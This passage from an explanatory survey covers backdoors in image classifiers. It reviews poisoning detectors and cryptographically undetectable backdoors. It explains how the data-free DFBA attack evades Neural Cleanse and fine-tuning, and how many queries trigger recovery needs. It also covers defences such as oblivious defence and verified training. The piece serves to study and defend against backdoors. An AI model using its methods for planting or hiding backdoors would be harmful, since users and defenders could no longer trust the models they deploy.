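| Clean-label, with adversarial changes | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, without adversarial changes | 10% | 52.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new detector kept accuracy on triggered images above 83% in all eight tests but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better in six tests but much worse in the last row, where its assumption is least likely to hold.

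### What a weak trigger does to this detector

None of the eight attacks used cover samples or several target classes to weaken the trigger. But in the third row, the trigger had little effect even without a defence, lowering accuracy from 86.9% to 75.6%. The strength measure still separated triggered training images from clean ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), so this method can detect a trigger even when the attack success rate is low.

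The detector initially failed in only one case, where the trigger was very effective. At a poisoning rate of 5%, even half of the training set contained about 1,250 triggered images, enough for the network to learn the backdoor as well as it could. One more example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero and the AUC fell to 0.61. Training each network on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. An attack can succeed only if the output rises somewhere between zero and the full number of poisoned images, but the detector measures that rise at only one point in the range and may miss it.

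Cover samples and all-to-X attacks could cause a different failure by making the trigger weaker than some natural feature, and the detector would then remove ordinary pictures instead of poisoned ones. If half of the pictures with a yellow square keep their correct labels, one more picture with a square is as likely to weaken the association with "truck" as to strengthen it. In an all-to-X attack, training on a cat picture with the trigger does little to help the network learn the target label for a truck picture with the trigger.

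Khaddaj and colleagues argue that in such a case the natural feature would itself be a more effective trigger, so there is no basis for a defence to single out the attacker's trigger. That may be true of the data, but it doesn't help the user much, because the attacker's trigger only has to work often enough and lead to the class the attacker wants.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a supplier who trains a loan classifier for a bank. With a secret key, the supplier can alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one trained honestly.

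Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves like the original.

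A user would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. This is infeasible if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

This guarantee holds against users who can submit inputs but can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the part that checks signatures, so someone who examined the weights might notice it but still couldn't activate the backdoor without the key.

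Their second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only a narrow kind of model. One version uses random Fourier features, which give a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest supplier chooses the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier chooses vectors that look random but have a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts each term by about half a period. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, and the model's answer flips to the opposite class.

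Telling these vectors from truly random ones would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems on which much post-quantum encryption depends. The paper also describes a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, based on a different hardness assumption.

### Why poisoned models may still be detectable

These proofs show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that ordinary ones are undetectable. In the second construction, the supplier uses the correct data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. In BadNets, the network learns its backdoor from mislabelled pictures, which can leave traces in the data and the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues note that existing defences suggest data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

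The kind of network matters too. Image classifiers usually have many layers, and training changes all of them. It is still unknown whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights could survive that training and stay undetectable to someone who examines the model.

The guarantee also applies to a user who examines the model before an attack. In the version with Fourier features, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so according to the paper, anyone who sees one triggered input can activate the backdoor on others. A run-time detector might therefore get information that a detector inspecting the model doesn't have in the proof.

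TrojAI's detectors found many ordinary backdoors, but if the result's cryptographic assumptions hold, no detector can guarantee that every model from an untrusted supplier that passes its test is clean.

### A claim of provable undetectability

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim about deeper networks and an ordinary patch. Its attack, DFBA, changes a few weights of a trained classifier without data or retraining. A path of one neuron per layer responds to the patch and pushes the output towards the target class. On ten models across five datasets, the patch worked on every test image, and the attack lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points.

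The patch has all the properties of a strong trigger, so Neural Cleanse might be expected to find it. Cao and colleagues say they prove that it can't. Their proofs depend on a condition that every input x used by the detector must meet:

Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)| ≥ λ

The sum is over the pixels that the patch would cover. For each pixel, xₙ is its value in the input, δₙ is its value in the patch, and wₙ is the weight the attacker gives it. The condition holds when the input differs from the patch by at least the threshold λ. The path then stays inactive, and the model behaves exactly like a copy without those neurons.

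One proposition applies this to detectors that use only the model's outputs, and another to detectors that use only its gradients. If all their inputs meet the condition, these detectors give the same result for the backdoored model as for the copy.

Clean pictures almost always meet this condition. Only one of the test images for the ten models activated the path. But Neural Cleanse changes the pixels of clean pictures until the prediction changes, so the condition must also hold for every altered picture it tries. The proofs don't show that it does, and it can't hold for every possible search, because Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern can describe the attacker's patch exactly.

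The propositions therefore show that the search finds no sign of the backdoor until it comes very close to the patch. Such a trigger is an extreme version of the narrow triggers that GRASP and BELT produce. Only experiments can show whether the search ever comes that close, and the evidence is limited. Neural Cleanse detected none of five backdoored models on MNIST and none of five on CIFAR-10.

A search designed for this attack could do better. Every pixel in the published patch has either the lowest or highest possible value. A 4×4 patch on a greyscale MNIST image therefore has only 65,536 possible patterns, and a computer could try them all on a few pictures. A colour patch of the same size has about 281 trillion, so trying every pattern is practical only for very small patches. Cao and colleagues report no such test.

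The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that examine the weights. The basic attack sets many weights to zero and leaves a first-layer neuron that is almost never active on clean data. A defender could look for either of these. Cao and colleagues describe a variant that hides both and still evades Neural Cleanse, but they acknowledge that it loses the theoretical guarantee. They also had to change the attack so that it would survive pruning.

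### How many queries does a search need?

A user with only query access also faces a limit on how many inputs they can submit. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) study how many queries such a user needs to find a working trigger when the model returns only a label. Any pattern with a high enough success rate counts, even if it differs from the attacker's own trigger. The user may use unlimited computing power between queries.

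For a simple random search, the answer depends on the share ρ of candidate triggers that work. Trying ln(2/δ)/ρ candidates, each on enough images to estimate its success rate, keeps the chance of failure below δ. If one candidate in 10,000 works and the user accepts a 5% chance of failure, about 37,000 candidates is enough.

A search that uses earlier answers to choose the next query may need far fewer queries. Hwang and Seok prove that the minimum number it needs can't be calculated from triggers' success rates, even together with how often each query returns each label. They construct two families of backdoored models, FAST and SLOW, that match on both measures. Each family has H possible models, and each model has one working trigger. The user knows the whole family but not which of its models they have.

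FAST and SLOW models differ in how much a user can learn from the wrong labels. Each useful query to a FAST model can halve the main group of remaining possibilities, while an unlucky user of a SLOW model eliminates only one possibility per query from a large group. The minimum number of queries that guarantees success is log₂(2H/3) for FAST and H/3 − 1 for SLOW, except in the smallest case. If the user learns only whether the model returned the target class, both families need H − 1 queries.

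| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Only "target" or "not target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

The last row follows from the formulas. For the first three rows, Hwang and Seok trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 4×4 patches as triggers. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the constructed families, so the exact minimums apply to these trained networks too. Clean accuracy was at least 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the original model.

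The gap between the families remains if the user accepts a fixed chance of failure. But the result concerns finding a trigger in a model already known to have a backdoor, not deciding whether it has one. Real users also don't have a complete list of possible models and triggers, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum for DeBackdoor or any other practical detector. It shows that one backdoor can be much harder to recover than another with the same success rate, and that a service that hides its wrong labels can make recovery even harder.

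### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods for doing this without detecting the backdoor. They run the model on random inputs and calculate the answer from those outputs, so they don't rely on the model's output for the input the attacker chose.

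They illustrate the idea with a faulty program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n. To add 20 and 30 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 57. The program calculates 20 + 57 = 77 and 30 − 57 = 73, and then 77 + 73 = 50, all modulo 100. The user never asks for 20 + 30, so it doesn't matter if the program gets that sum wrong. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, this three-step calculation is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

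This works because addition has a known structure that links one answer to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain Boolean functions, including shallow decision trees. The methods need no access to the weights and assume nothing about the supplier's model that the user can't check. They work even against cryptographically undetectable backdoors.

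But these removal methods can't work for every kind of data, so they need assumptions, just as detection does. For example, nobody has a simple formula that links the correct label of one photograph to the correct labels of random others. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an input, seems easier to apply to images. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it can stop small changes from having a large effect on the output, while keeping the model about as accurate on average if the true labels vary smoothly. It doesn't stop an attacker who can make larger changes. The 2024 paper adds that a supplier can corrupt the predictions for a whole neighbourhood around a chosen input. The model then gives the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies,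 with no noticeable loss of average accuracy.

PatchCleanser, a defence against small patches, covers different parts of the image and compares the predictions. Cao and colleagues found that it reduced DFBA's success on ImageNet to the level of random guessing when the trigger was small. A larger patch, covering 1.9% of the image, still worked every time, as did two small patches placed far apart. PatchCleanser's guarantee applies only if the trigger stays within a known size and a single cover can hide all of it.

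Retraining is less certain to work. DFBA still succeeded every time after fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images. I-BAU, which alternates between reconstructing and unlearning triggers, cut DFBA's success rate to 10%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 80.2% to 18.6%. The 2022 paper also proves that a supplier can rewrite any network so that fine-tuning has no effect on it. A user would probably notice that fine-tuning changed nothing, but that wouldn't tell them how to remove a backdoor.

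### Controlling the data and the training

Someone who trains their own model can limit how much a few images can affect it. Khaddaj and colleagues describe defences that train separate networks on different parts of the data and combine their predictions. Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 30 choosing "cat" and 12 choosing "truck". Three poisoned images can affect at most three networks, so they can't change the result, whatever the trigger looks like. But each network sees much less data and may miss rare but useful features. At competitive accuracy, these defences can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisoned images.

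This doesn't help a user who gets a finished model from someone else. DFBA needs no training data, so the supplier could add a backdoor to a network that was trained on carefully checked pictures. A record of where the data came from is useful only if the user knows that nobody changed the model after training.

The supplier could instead give a cryptographic proof that they ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since their second construction changes only those numbers. The user could supply them, or several organisations could generate them together, provided at least one is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The user must also specify the training in advance, so this approach suits a user renting computing power better than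 one who needs the supplier's expertise. Even a valid proof wouldn't reveal a backdoor from poisoned images in the agreed data.
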